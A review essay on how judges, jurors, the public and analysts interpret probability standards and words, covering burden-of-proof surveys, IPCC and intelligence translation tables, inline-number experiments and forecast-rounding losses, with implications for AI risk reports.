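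The full set of answers is better evidence of a problem. About half of the judges put probable cause above 50 per cent, although appeal courts have said that an officer's belief need not be more likely true than false. The name may partly explain this. In a 1999 case that Seltzer and colleagues quote, the District of Columbia's appeal court found it "somewhat perplexing" that a cause could be "probable" without being more likely than not.

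### What jurors and students say

Simon and Mahan put the same questions to 69 people on jury duty in Champaign County, Illinois, and to 88 sociology students. Both groups had just listened to a recorded murder trial and deliberated about it.

| Group | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Preponderance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 8.9 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| Students | 8.9 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Jurors | 7.9 | 7.7 | 0.2 |

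(*Legal Standards By The Numbers* gives 7.3 for both lay groups' reading of a preponderance. That is the figure they thought a jury would use, not their own.)

On average, the jurors set almost the same threshold for a civil verdict as for a criminal one. This fits the mock-juror experiments in which verbal instructions did not change verdicts. The jurors seem to have misunderstood both standards, since their figure for reasonable doubt was one point below the judges' and their figure for a preponderance was 1.6 points above.

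The judges guessed that juries would put a preponderance at 6.2, very close to their own reading and well below the jurors' actual 7.7. When Simon asked whether courts should instead have jurors estimate probabilities, over 90 per cent of the judges preferred the existing system. One reason they gave was that "jurors understand what the burdens of proof are intended to convey".

Later studies have found even lower lay thresholds for reasonable doubt. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Contarino (2021) reviews a 1996 experiment in which Irwin Horowitz and Laird Kirkpatrick gave 480 adults one of five instructions. Those told that the proof must leave them "firmly convinced" set an average threshold of 76 per cent. The other four groups averaged between 58 and 67 per cent, with 59 for the group given no definition. The law does not define proof beyond reasonable doubt as 90 per cent certainty, and many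 judges give other figures. Contarino nonetheless treats the judges' 90 per cent as the correct answer and concludes that jurors misunderstand the standard.

Wording can also affect how much people differ in interpreting a standard. Mueller-Johnson, Dhami and Lundrigan (2017), in *Effects of Judicial Instructions and Juror Characteristics*, tested two common instructions on members of the public. Telling people they must be "sure" of guilt made their interpretations vary less than leaving the standard undefined did. People told they must be "firmly convinced" said they understood the standard better. Neither instruction made people more confident about applying it.

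### Membership functions

Most surveys ask for a single number, but a person may think several numbers fit a phrase, some better than others. Psychologists record this with a *membership function*, which shows how well one person thinks each probability fits the phrase. The idea comes from the mathematics of fuzzy sets, in which something can partly belong to a category.

Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson (2015), in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, used the method with employees of a large pharmaceutical company in Britain. It works as follows:

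1. The participant reads an instruction. One version requires proof strong enough that a sensible person would be "willing to act" on it when making major decisions in life.
2. The participant sees 21 percentages, from 0 to 100 in steps of five, each with its own rating scale.
3. On each scale, the participant marks how well that percentage could stand in for the phrase, from "not at all" to "absolutely".
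4. The researchers plot the 21 ratings as a curve. They note its *peak*, the percentage that fits best, its *minimum*, the lowest percentage that fits at all, and the width of the range that fits to some degree.

Suppose a juror rates everything up to 65 per cent "not at all", gives gradually higher ratings from 70 per cent, rates 90 per cent "absolutely", and gives 95 and 100 per cent slightly lower ratings. Her minimum is 70, her peak is 90 and her width is 30. The ratings are not probabilities and need not add up to one. (Dhami and colleagues call the width "spread", a word used here only for differences between people.)

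The same participants also gave a *direct rating*, a single figure for how much proof would make them willing to find someone guilty. For the "willing to act" instruction, the direct rating averaged 89 per cent and the peak 95, while the minimum was 41. Across the two instructions they tested this way, Dhami and colleagues found a correlation of 0.50 between direct ratings and peaks, so people who were high on one measure tended to be high on the other, but far from always. They suggest that the measures differ because a direct rating is the least proof that would be enough, while the peak is the figure that best fits the phrase.

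The average width was 58.5 points, which Dhami and colleagues take as a sign that each person's idea of the standard is vague. That probably overstates the vagueness, because the width mostly repeats what the minimum already showed. The average minimum and the average width add up to almost exactly 100, so nearly everyone's range must have extended to the top of the scale. This is to be expected, since a person who would act on 90 per cent proof would also act on 100.

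The experiment's main finding concerns a different instruction, preferred by many American courts, which describes a doubt that would make a reasonable person "hesitate to act". The direct rating for this instruction averaged only 40 per cent, and Dhami and colleagues conclude that the wording greatly lowers the standard of proof. But they had asked this group how much *doubt* would make them hesitate. Someone who would hesitate at 10 per cent doubt wants about 90 per cent proof, which is a strict standard, but their answer of 10 would be counted as extremely lenient. Some participants may have answered in terms of doubt and others in terms of proof, which could also explain why their answers varied so much. The figures for the "willing to act" instruction do not have this problem.

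### Sympathy for the defendant

A person's threshold may also change from case to case. Conklin (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt Ratcheting*, gave each of 98 students one of three short case summaries. In one, a man had allegedly assaulted an elderly woman on a dare. In the other two, a tired student working a night shift during exams had allegedly sold a can of beer to a 20-year-old. These two differed only in the clerk's name, Lisa or Tom.

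The students gave a verdict, rated how certain they were of guilt, and then stated the minimum certainty that "beyond a reasonable doubt" requires. Their thresholds averaged 61.9 per cent in the assault case and 80.2 per cent in the two clerk cases. Conklin concludes that people raise the standard to acquit defendants they like and lower it to convict those they dislike.

The cases differ in more than sympathy, however, since wrongly acquitting a violent stranger may do more harm than wrongly acquitting a shop clerk. By the cost formula, a threshold of 80.2 per cent implies that a false conviction is about four times as bad as a false acquittal, and one of 61.9 per cent implies about 1.6 times. The students may have been weighing the danger to other people, which Conklin mentions as a likely motive. But all three of Simon and Mahan's groups set a higher threshold for murder than for petty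 theft. If seriousness usually makes people stricter, it does not easily explain why Conklin's students required less proof in the assault case.

The order of the questions is a bigger problem, because the students gave a verdict first and some may then have chosen a threshold to justify it. That would still be motivated reasoning, but it would not show that the threshold had influenced the verdict. The article also reports no significance tests, and one of its averages looks wrong. The overall threshold for the male clerk is 86.8 per cent, which is lower than the averages for both men (87.8) and women (91.8). Conklin's explanation is plausible, but this experiment supports it only weakly.

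He is right that modest changes in a threshold can matter. Suppose that the defendants who go to trial have probabilities of guilt spread evenly between 70 and 95 per cent. Raising the threshold from 75.2 per cent, the average among his conservative students, to 81.7, the average among his liberal ones, would reduce the conviction rate from 79 to 53 per cent. (Conklin gives a drop from 85.1 to 38 per cent, which does not fit an even spread.)

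### Stated and implied thresholds

Researchers can also infer a threshold from verdicts. They ask each juror how probable guilt is, record the juror's verdict, and look for the probability at which jurors switch from acquitting to convicting. This *implied threshold* may differ from the one jurors state.

In Simon's survey, 106 judges put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at ten out of ten. A judge who applied that standard literally could never convict, because a witness might always be lying or mistaken. Judges do convict, so these answers probably describe an ideal or a feeling of being sure rather than the threshold they use.

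The jurors' answers may show a similar mismatch. In Simon and Mahan's experiment, 32 jurors estimated the probability of guilt before voting. Those who then voted to convict gave an average estimate of 6.8 out of ten, but all 69 jurors later said, on average, that conviction required 7.9. Either the jurors who convicted had unusually low thresholds, or some of them convicted below the level they said was necessary. The published averages do not show which, and the 6.8 figure comes from only about a dozen jurors.

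Stated thresholds can also fail to reflect changes in behaviour. Among MacCoun's students, verdicts shifted while reported thresholds barely moved.

Asking for a number may change the verdict. Among Simon and Mahan's jurors, 51 per cent of those who voted before estimating a probability chose guilty, compared with 38 per cent of those who estimated first. Among the students, the figures were 20 and 9 per cent. Simon and Mahan had not predicted this, and suggest that making an estimate encourages caution. The groups were small and neither difference is statistically significant by itself, so the effect needs testing in a larger sample.

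### "Seven or eight" out of ten

Surveys of this kind have influenced a real case. In August 1998 several young men robbed a woman on a street in Washington, D.C. Almost a month later a detective showed her nine photographs, and she picked out a 16-year-old whom the court calls As.H. She said she was "very certain", but rated her certainty at "seven or eight" on a scale of one to ten. She gave the same rating at trial. No other evidence connected him with the robbery, and the trial judge found him guilty.

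The District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed that finding by two votes to one in *In re As.H.* (2004). The majority reasoned that the witness's rating left a 20 to 30 per cent possibility that the accused was innocent, which was a reasonable doubt as a matter of law. They cited Simon's survey, which they knew from a summary in a legal treatise, and inferred that "very few judges, if any" would accept a probability of 80 per cent and that none would accept 70.

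Simon's figures do not support that inference. Of her 347 judges, 108 set the threshold at 80 per cent or lower, including 27 who set it at 70 or lower. The majority also cited a poll of nine federal judges in New York, in which answers ranged from 76 to 95 per cent and two judges would have convicted at 80.

Even a perfect survey would not have settled the case, because a witness's certainty is not the probability of guilt. A trial judge might reasonably trust a cautious witness who says "eight" more than a rash one who says "ten". Judge Farrell, who dissented, pointed out that this witness was careful. On the night of the robbery, the witness had told the police that they had detained the wrong young men. But she had seen the robbers at night and under stress, so the probability of guilt could also have been lower than her rating.

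Still, the appeal judges could compare the number with the standard. If she had said only that she was "very certain", they would have found it much harder to overturn the trial judge's decision to believe her.

Giving a number can also reveal that a judge misunderstands the standard. In *McCullough v. State*, a 1983 Nevada case that Conklin cites, a trial judge described reasonable doubt as about "seven and a half" on a scale of zero to ten. The state's highest court held that this was serious enough to overturn the verdict. Fifty of Simon's judges gave that figure or lower. If a judge who shares their view reads the approved wording to the jury instead, the defendant has no such ground for appeal.

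### The debate over giving jurors a number

American courts have generally refused to assign a number to reasonable doubt, for three main reasons. One is that the number would be falsely precise. Farrell called the attempt to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold". Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, wrote that numerical probabilities help with investments and gambling but would probably not help a jury. Contarino doubts that "90% certainty" is any clearer to a juror than "reasonable doubt".

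Courts also worry about openly accepting a rate of error. Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), the classic statement of this objection, suggests that it may be "intrinsically immoral" to convict someone while telling oneself there is a one in twenty chance he is innocent. Tribe thought that insisting on the greatest certainty reasonably attainable shows respect for the accused, even though some mistakes will still happen.

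The remaining objection is that much of the evidence in a trial cannot be counted. The judges in Simon's survey said that percentages could not capture all the tangible and intangible factors in a finding of guilt. Tribe feared that a numerical standard would encourage lawyers to introduce more statistics, and that jurors would misunderstand them or give them too much weight.

In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2019), Pi, Parisi and Luppi answer these objections and argue that judges should tell jurors to convict only if they are more than a stated percentage certain of guilt. Their main evidence is Kagehiro and Stanton's finding that numerical definitions changed verdicts in the intended direction. They go too far in saying that verbal definitions have no measurable effect, since MacCoun's had one, but their case for numbers does not depend on that claim.

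Pi and colleagues say that if jurors consistently apply a lower threshold than the judge states, the judge can state a higher one to compensate. This would correct an average error but not the differences between jurors. Suppose that, when told 80 per cent, half of the jurors apply 60 per cent and half apply 84, for an average of 72. Telling them 89 per cent might raise the average to 80, but if each juror's threshold rises in proportion, the gap between the two groups will widen slightly.

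Their reply to Tribe is stronger. The reasonable doubt standard replaced a rule under which English juries acquitted if they had any doubt at all, so it already accepts some risk of convicting the innocent. Leaving that risk unstated does not reduce it. Pi and colleagues add that few defendants would object to an explicit error rate if it improved their chances of acquittal. This does not fully answer Tribe, who cared about what a conviction expresses as well as how often juries are wrong. But anyone who prefers words for that reason should accept that words may lead to more wrongful convictions.

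A numerical standard does not require numerical evidence. A juror can feel 90 per cent sure after hearing a witness without calculating anything. Pi and colleagues note that a court could exclude statistics altogether and still state the threshold as a percentage. Statistical evidence has become common in criminal trials even without a numerical standard.

A court that accepted these arguments would still have to choose a threshold. Pi and colleagues propose deriving it from the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions that judges already quote with approval, but jurists have favoured different ratios. Matthew Hale's five to one gives a threshold of 83 per cent, Blackstone's ten to one gives 91, and John Fortescue's twenty to one gives 95. If defendants' probabilities of guilt were spread evenly between 70 and 95 per cent, as in the earlier example, juries would convict about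 47 per cent of them under Hale's ratio, 16 per cent under Blackstone's and none under Fortescue's.

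## Reader experiments: words, translation tables and numbers in the text

In 1951 analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped write the warning, later asked the colleagues who had agreed to that phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ran from about 20 to about 80 per cent, a disagreement they had not noticed when they settled on the wording. Collins, in *Words of estimative probability*, quotes Kent's remark that "it appeared that we were misusing the words". Kent proposed giving each probability word a fixed numerical range, and many organisations now publish translation tables that do this.

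### Two translation tables

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, uses one such table, and some writers want AI researchers to adopt its terms. The US intelligence community uses another, which it set out in a 2015 directive called ICD 203.

| ICD 203 term | Range | IPCC term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
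| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| | | More likely than not | 50–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

Four terms appear in both tables with different ranges. For example, an intelligence analyst would call an event with a 15 per cent chance "very unlikely", while a climate scientist would call it "unlikely".

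The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an event with a 0.5 per cent chance is unlikely, very unlikely and exceptionally unlikely. The panel's 2007 report printed only one end of most ranges, such as "greater than 66%" for "likely", though its later reports give both ends. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, point out that a reader who sees only the lower end could reasonably assume that "likely" stops at 90 per cent, where "very likely" begins, although the panel means it to include anything up to 100.

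The ICD 203 ranges meet without overlapping, but they include no term for a probability below 1 per cent. The IPCC has one, "exceptionally unlikely", which covers both a 1 in 150 chance and a 1 in a million chance.

### Sentences from climate reports

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested the IPCC's table for translating probability words into numbers. Participants read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and estimated the probability each one was meant to convey. One group saw only the words, and another could also consult the table. A third group saw an inline number, which is a number or range printed beside the word each time it appears, and their estimates came closest to the panel's intended meanings.

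Budescu, Por and Broomell repeated the comparison in 2012 with a nationally representative American sample. Wintle and colleagues report that 21 per cent of best estimates fell inside the official range when readers saw only words, 19 per cent when they could consult the table, and 30 per cent when the number was in the sentence. The table therefore did not measurably improve agreement. Readers also barely distinguished "unlikely" from "likely", giving average estimates of 44 and 54 per cent respectively.

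The problem extends beyond Americans and English. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, used 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. In every sample, Budescu (2016) reports, the public read the panel's statements as closer to 50 per cent than the scientists had intended. According to a summary from Fordham University, where Budescu works, the panel called an increase in heat waves "very likely", meaning a chance of more than 90 per cent, and most readers took this to mean about 70 per cent. That reading at least triples the implied chance that the scientists are wrong, from under 10 per cent to about 30.

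Inline numbers also helped in the international study, where they doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme words. Wintle and colleagues report that when participants had to click to see the table, they opened it only about one time in eight.

Harris, Corner, Xu and Du compared how British and Chinese readers interpreted the IPCC's probability phrases in *Lost in translation?* (2013). British readers' interpretations differed somewhat from the IPCC's definitions, while Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more and varied more from person to person. A translation table written for one language may therefore need retesting in another.

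Agreement stayed surprisingly low even when the text gave the correct number. Budescu and colleagues attribute part of this to motivated reasoning, because people's readings correlated with their beliefs about climate change. Someone who doubts that heat waves are becoming more frequent may give their own estimate when asked for the scientists' estimate. The one-sided ranges probably also contributed. In a later experiment by Harris, Por and Broomell, readings of "unlikely" and "likely" moved further from 50 per cent when the text gave both ends of the range, as in "0–33%", than when it gave only one, as in "<33%".

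### Four ways of showing the range

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the intelligence community's table. Their 924 participants were members of the public, just over half of them Australian, who had expressed interest in a larger research project. Each read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, two for each of the terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". They then gave a minimum, a best and a maximum estimate of the probability the writer had meant.

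Wintle and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four formats:

- *Control*: the sentence contained only the word.
- *Table*: a link opened the full translation table in a new window.
- *Tooltip*: the range appeared when the participant moved the mouse over the word.
- *Brackets*: the range followed the word in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

They scored each answer by its overlap with the official range. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 per cent and the official range is 5 to 20, the ranges share 10 points (5 to 15) and together cover 19 (1 to 20), so the overlap is 10/19, or about 53 per cent. If the ranges do not touch, the score is negative.

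Only brackets made a large difference to average overlap, which was 32 per cent in the control group, 39 with the table, 40 with the tooltip and 66 with brackets.

The table and the tooltip failed partly because many participants ignored them. Only 47 per cent of the table group opened the table, and they did so for about two of the eight sentences on average. Their average overlap was 44 per cent. In the tooltip group, 46 per cent said they had used the feature, for four or five sentences on average, and their overlap was 49 per cent. People who look things up are probably more careful than average, so these scores should overstate how well the two formats work. But the participants behind the 44 per cent figure had not opened the table for most of the sentences, so it is poor evidence of how well a table works when someone reads it.

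### What the remaining third means

A reader can understand the word and still score below 100 per cent, because a range narrower than the official one lowers the overlap. For example, a reader who sees "likely (55–80%)" and answers "60 to 75" has understood it but scores only 60 per cent. An overlap of 66 per cent therefore does not mean that a third of readers misunderstood the word, since part of the shortfall comes from readers who gave narrower ranges.

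Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, rescored the same data to remove the penalty. They measured the share of each reader's range that fell inside the official range, so an answer of 60 to 75 now scored 100 per cent. They also dropped some answers that Wintle and colleagues had repaired.

| Format | Overlap, Wintle and colleagues | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best estimates inside the official range |
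|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Tooltip | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

(The last column uses Wintle and colleagues' figures. Mandel and Irwin's are within 3 points of them.)

The more lenient measure hardly changes the ranking of the formats, but it does change the absolute figures. On this measure, readers who saw only the words agreed with the official ranges about half the time, and adding ranges in brackets raised this by 31 points rather than 34. In the last column, which is the easiest to interpret, nearly one in five best estimates fell outside a range that the reader could see in the sentence.

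Some of these were probably slips, which no format can prevent. Mandel and Irwin found that 2.6 per cent of answers had a minimum above the maximum, and in another 5.3 per cent the best estimate lay outside the person's own limits. Other participants may have given their own opinion about Afghanistan or the Islamic State, as people seem to have done with the climate sentences. Wintle and colleagues found no link between political orientation and best estimates, but they did not ask what participants thought about the particular events.

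The score for brackets also needs some care because the task was close to copying. Participants saw the range on the screen and had to say what the authors meant, so a good score shows that they noticed the range and accepted it as the definition. Kagehiro and Stanton's mock jurors, unlike these participants, had to make a decision, so their verdicts are better evidence that people act on a number as well as repeat it.

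### Words, numbers or both

If readers get most of the meaning from a range in brackets, a writer could leave out the word. Mandel and Irwin tested this in a separate experiment with 1,202 online participants, using NATO's translation table, which puts "unlikely" at 10 to 40 per cent and "likely" at 60 to 90. Everyone first saw the table and then read an invented forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave the probability as a word, a range, or both.

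Among readers whose table included the numbers, average overlap with NATO's ranges was 40 per cent when the text gave only the word, 72 per cent when it gave the word with its range, and 75 per cent when it gave only the range. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant, so leaving out the word had no measurable effect.

These participants had seen the table moments earlier, so readers' failure to look it up can't be the only reason that tables have so little effect. When the forecast used only a word, even participants who chose to review the table again before answering gave answers that agreed less with NATO's ranges than those of readers who could see the range as they answered.

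The juror studies left open whether a ranking of words would work as well as numbers, and this experiment gives some evidence. Half of the people whose forecast used only a word had seen the table without its numbers, as a ranked list. Their best estimates were no worse than those of the half who had seen the numbers, although their overlap was lower, at 33 per cent against 40. So numbers helped a lot when they appeared in the forecast, but added little to a ranking when readers saw them once in a table. This counts somewhat against Kagehiro's idea that numbers help mainly by showing where a standard lies in relation to the others, because the ranked list also showed this and its readers still did badly.

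Mandel and Irwin's experiment probably exaggerates how badly people discriminate between "likely" and "unlikely". Among people who read only a word, the median estimates for the two were almost the same, and both were close to 50 per cent. But the forecast said it was likely (or unlikely) that "half of these civilians" would survive or die, and some participants may have given that "half" as their estimate. Some 37 per cent of the word-only group answered between 49 and 51, compared with 9 per cent of those who saw both the word and the range and 6 per cent of those who saw only the range. When Mandel and Irwin excluded these people, the median readings of both words fell inside NATO's ranges, and the format no longer had a statistically significant effect on how well readers told the two levels apart. Readers who saw only the word still agreed less well with NATO's ranges, so the experiment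 still supports putting numbers in the text.

Mandel and Irwin prefer numbers alone partly because a reader could easily mistake a range that defines a word for the analyst's own estimate. In the sentence "It is likely [55–80%] that they will attack next week", the range defines "likely". The analyst may have thought the probability of this attack was 75 to 85 per cent, which falls across two categories. If the analyst drops the word, the range can give the estimate itself, and a wide range can show that the analyst is unsure.

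The phrase "very low (below 1%)" in an AI developer's risk report would be ambiguous in the same way. Readers would not know whether the developer had estimated the risk at just under 1 per cent or had placed it somewhere in a category whose upper limit is 1 per cent.

### A quiz with 150,000 judgements

Experiments on formats test only a few probability words. *CAPphrase* (Kucharski, 2026) covers a wider set, using answers from 5,174 people to an online quiz. Each person saw ten pairs of phrases and chose the phrase in each pair that conveyed the higher probability. They then gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. Together, the two tasks produced more than 150,000 judgements. Researchers have since asked language models similar questions.

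People largely agree on the order of the phrases, but less on the probability each one conveys. *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), an analysis that the AI model Claude Fable 5 produced without human direction, ranks the phrases using only the paired choices. That ranking is almost identical to the one based on the percentages people gave (correlation 0.995). However, the middle 80 per cent of answers for "realistic possibility" run from 25 to 80 per cent, close to the range Kent found for "serious possibility". The quiz's median for "realistic possibility" was 60 per cent, whereas British intelligence analysts officially use it for a chance of 40 to 50 per cent, as Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*.

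Because the same people did both tasks, their answers can also be checked for consistency. With ties excluded, people's paired choices matched their own percentages 99 per cent of the time when their percentages for the two phrases differed by more than 40 points. When the percentages differed by less than 5 points, the choices contradicted them 27 per cent of the time. Random choices would contradict them half the time, so people do have some sense of small differences between phrases, but not a dependable one.

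Not all disagreement between readers comes from this sort of wavering. Kucharski's quiz repeated one pair at the end, in reverse order. Ponce (2026), in *A divided crowd doesn't mean most people change their answers*, looked at 612 people whose repeated pair had divided the participants fairly evenly. Only 12.3 per cent of them changed their answer, whereas two different people would have disagreed 46.5 per cent of the time. Some may have remembered their answer from a few minutes before, but the gap still suggests that many people have settled but differing ideas of what these words mean. A shared definition can correct differences of that kind, though not random slips.

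The quiz probably makes words look clearer than they are in practice. Its participants saw all 19 phrases and could compare them, while a juror or the reader of a risk report usually sees one or two. The participants were also volunteers, mostly well-educated native speakers of English. Their average for "likely" was 73 per cent, while Britons who were asked a similar question in YouGov's *How likely is likely?* gave an average of 6.65 out of ten.

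### Words for small probabilities

A report on catastrophic risks mostly needs words for low probabilities. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, gives the quiz results for each phrase. The last column of the table takes the range covering the middle 80 per cent of answers and divides its highest value by its lowest.

| Phrase | Median | Middle 80% of answers | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
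| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–10% | 10 |
| Remote chance | 5% | 1–20% | 20 |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% | 20 |
| Improbable | 10% | 1–30% | 30 |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% | 6 |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% | 1.4 |

People's readings of "remote chance" and "likely" vary by similar amounts in percentage points, with standard deviations of 9.9 and 10.3. But expected harm is proportional to probability, so the ratio between readings matters more when calculating it. A reader who takes "remote chance" to mean 20 per cent expects twenty times as much harm as one who takes it to mean 1 per cent. For "likely", the same comparison gives a factor of 1.4.

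The true disagreement may be larger still, because these methods measure small probabilities badly. Participants in Wintle and colleagues' study answered on a slider with 101 positions, so someone who thought "very unlikely" meant 1 in 10,000 could choose only 0 or 1 per cent. More than half of the percentages in Kucharski's quiz were multiples of ten. None of these experiments shows whether readers would distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

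In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, participants' interpretations varied more for negative words than for positive ones. The standard deviation of best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". They suggest that a positive word makes people think about how something could happen, while a negative one draws attention to its not happening and leaves the event itself vague. Another possible explanation is that some people misread the word. Kucharski removes extreme outliers from his analysis partly because a hurried participant may read "highly unlikely" as "highly likely".

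Drug leaflets use words like "common" and "rare" for much smaller probabilities than people do in ordinary speech. Mandel and Irwin mention that the European Commission recommends a translation table for side effects, in which "common" means up to 1 in 10 patients, "uncommon" up to 1 in 100, "rare" up to 1 in 1,000 and "very rare" up to 1 in 10,000. If patients read "rare" roughly the way the quiz participants read "remote chance", they would put the risk at around 5 per cent, at least fifty times too high.

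Knapp, Gardner and Woolf tested labels of this kind in 2016, using information about the side effects of a cancer treatment. Some participants saw a word and a number, such as "common" with "up to 1 in 10", and others saw only the number. Both groups overestimated the risks, but those who also saw the word overestimated them by much more, and their estimates varied more.

This seems to conflict with the NATO experiment, where adding a word to a range did no harm. The difference is probably in how well the words fit the numbers. Most people would accept "likely" as a description of a 60 to 90 per cent chance, but few would call something "common" if it happened to fewer than 1 person in 10, so the word raises their estimate. If that is right, a company could safely print a word beside a number when the two agree in everyday English, but should expect confusion if it defined "low risk" as,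 for example, less than 1 in 100,000. Nobody appears to have tested that combination directly, and the two experiments differ in other ways.

### Severe outcomes and common ones

A word's meaning also depends on the event it describes. People tend to read the same word as a higher probability when the outcome is severe or common. A "slight chance" of rain sounds more probable in a wet month than in a dry one. Wintle and colleagues cite this research as a reason translation tables fail. Even weather forecasters, who are trained to match particular phrases to particular numbers, varied as much as other people when the context changed.

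Serious harms are often rare, so the two effects can work in opposite directions. If a doctor says that a drug "rarely" causes headaches and "rarely" causes blindness, the severity of blindness should raise a patient's estimate of its probability, while its rarity should lower that estimate. A catastrophe caused by AI would be about as severe as an outcome can be, and it has no precedent. We can't tell from these findings which effect would be stronger, and the answer may differ between readers. A worried reviewer could take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the writer intended, and a sceptical reviewer could take it to mean a lower one.

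Probability words also imply recommendations. In an experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, nearly three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when its effectiveness was described as "some possibility" as when it was described as "quite uncertain", although a separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the reverse. In November 2026, the University of Tokyo's *What's the chance of that?* announced further research in which positive and negative terms influenced people's decisions.

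So when a developer writes that a disaster is "unlikely", the word suggests going ahead, while "there is a small chance of disaster" suggests caution, even if the developer has the same probability in mind for both. Asking readers to translate the phrases into percentages would not reveal this difference.

### Professional analysts

Most of these participants were members of the public, but some readers of risk reports assess risks for a living. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) studied a small group of Canadian intelligence analysts and checked the results with a small British group. They concluded that the meanings the analysts gave the terms "simply do not match" the official tables.

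Wintle and colleagues followed a similar procedure with 809 members of the public and found a better match to ICD 203. The analysts read the most extreme terms as less extreme than the public did. This is not strong evidence that professionals understand the terms less well, because there were few analysts and the two groups did not answer identical questions. The comparison also covers only the typical range each group attached to a word, so it does not show whether analysts differ less from one another than members of the public do, which an evaluation team would most want to know.

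Ho and colleagues used the analysts' answers to build a new table whose ranges match how people already use the words. This approach should improve agreement without anyone having to learn new meanings, but it works poorly for rare events, because averaging many people's readings of an extreme term brings the result closer to the middle of the scale. Wintle and colleagues suggest that organisations may need to reserve some words for ranges as narrow as 0 to 1 per cent, regardless of how the public understands them.

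Analysts can get used to giving numbers. From 2004 to 2011, Alan Barnes had a Canadian intelligence unit print a figure out of ten beside its probability words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". His analysts resisted at first because they worried that readers would think the figures had been calculated scientifically. Barnes reported that they came to accept the practice and paid closer attention to their own judgements as a result. However, he had promoted the reform himself and had no comparison group. The unit used steps of a tenth, which are too coarse for most estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

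## Forecasters, AI experts and laboratory staff

Most of the people in these experiments were students, members of the public, judges or intelligence analysts. The people who write and review AI risk reports are mainly AI researchers, evaluators and company employees. The main gap in the evidence is how these readers interpret probability words, because searches turned up no study of it. Nobody seems to have asked evaluators what percentage "very low" conveys, or checked whether laboratory staff decide differently when a report says "low" instead of "very low".

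In *AIS terminology proposal*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, an AI researcher urged colleagues to adopt the IPCC's terms, mainly for the benefit of the public. The researcher assumed that scientists who disagree about AI "can deal with numerical probability ranges". Even if they can, they may not agree on what probability words mean. The Canadian analysts whom Ho and colleagues tested assessed risks for a living, but their readings still did not match the official tables. The researcher also conceded that the IPCC's terms are too coarse for very small probabilities, and thought numbers might be necessary there.

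### Rounding forecasts into words

Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, American military chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30 per cent. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he thought they meant the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, begin with this episode, then measure how much accuracy forecasts lose when words replace numbers.

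Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers predicted world events for a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They all answered in percentages. Friedman and colleagues worked out what would have happened to their accuracy if they had reported only a verbal category:

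1. They scored the original forecasts.
2. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the category it fell into. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast between 67 and 100 per cent became 83.3 per cent.
3. They scored the rounded forecasts and calculated how much larger the error had become.

They used the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives an event a 60 per cent chance scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, if it occurs and 0.6², or 0.36, if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

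The table shows the average increase in error under three vocabularies. The seven-term vocabulary comes from the intelligence directive ICD 203. The three-category vocabulary corresponds to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and the two-category vocabulary corresponds to phrases like "we assess", which imply only that something is more likely than not.

| Forecasters | Average Brier score | Seven official terms | Three categories | Two categories |
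|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | +0.7% | +11.8% | +31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | +0.5% | +5.9% | +15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | +0.8% | +17.8% | +48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | +6.1% | +236.1% | +562.0% |

(*Superforecasters* are the people whom the project ranked in the top 2 per cent each year.)

Friedman and colleagues correctly conclude that verbal categories consistently sacrifice accuracy, but the seven official terms reduced it only very slightly for most people. An increase of 0.7 per cent would take a score of 0.153 to about 0.154. The serious losses came from vocabularies of two or three categories.

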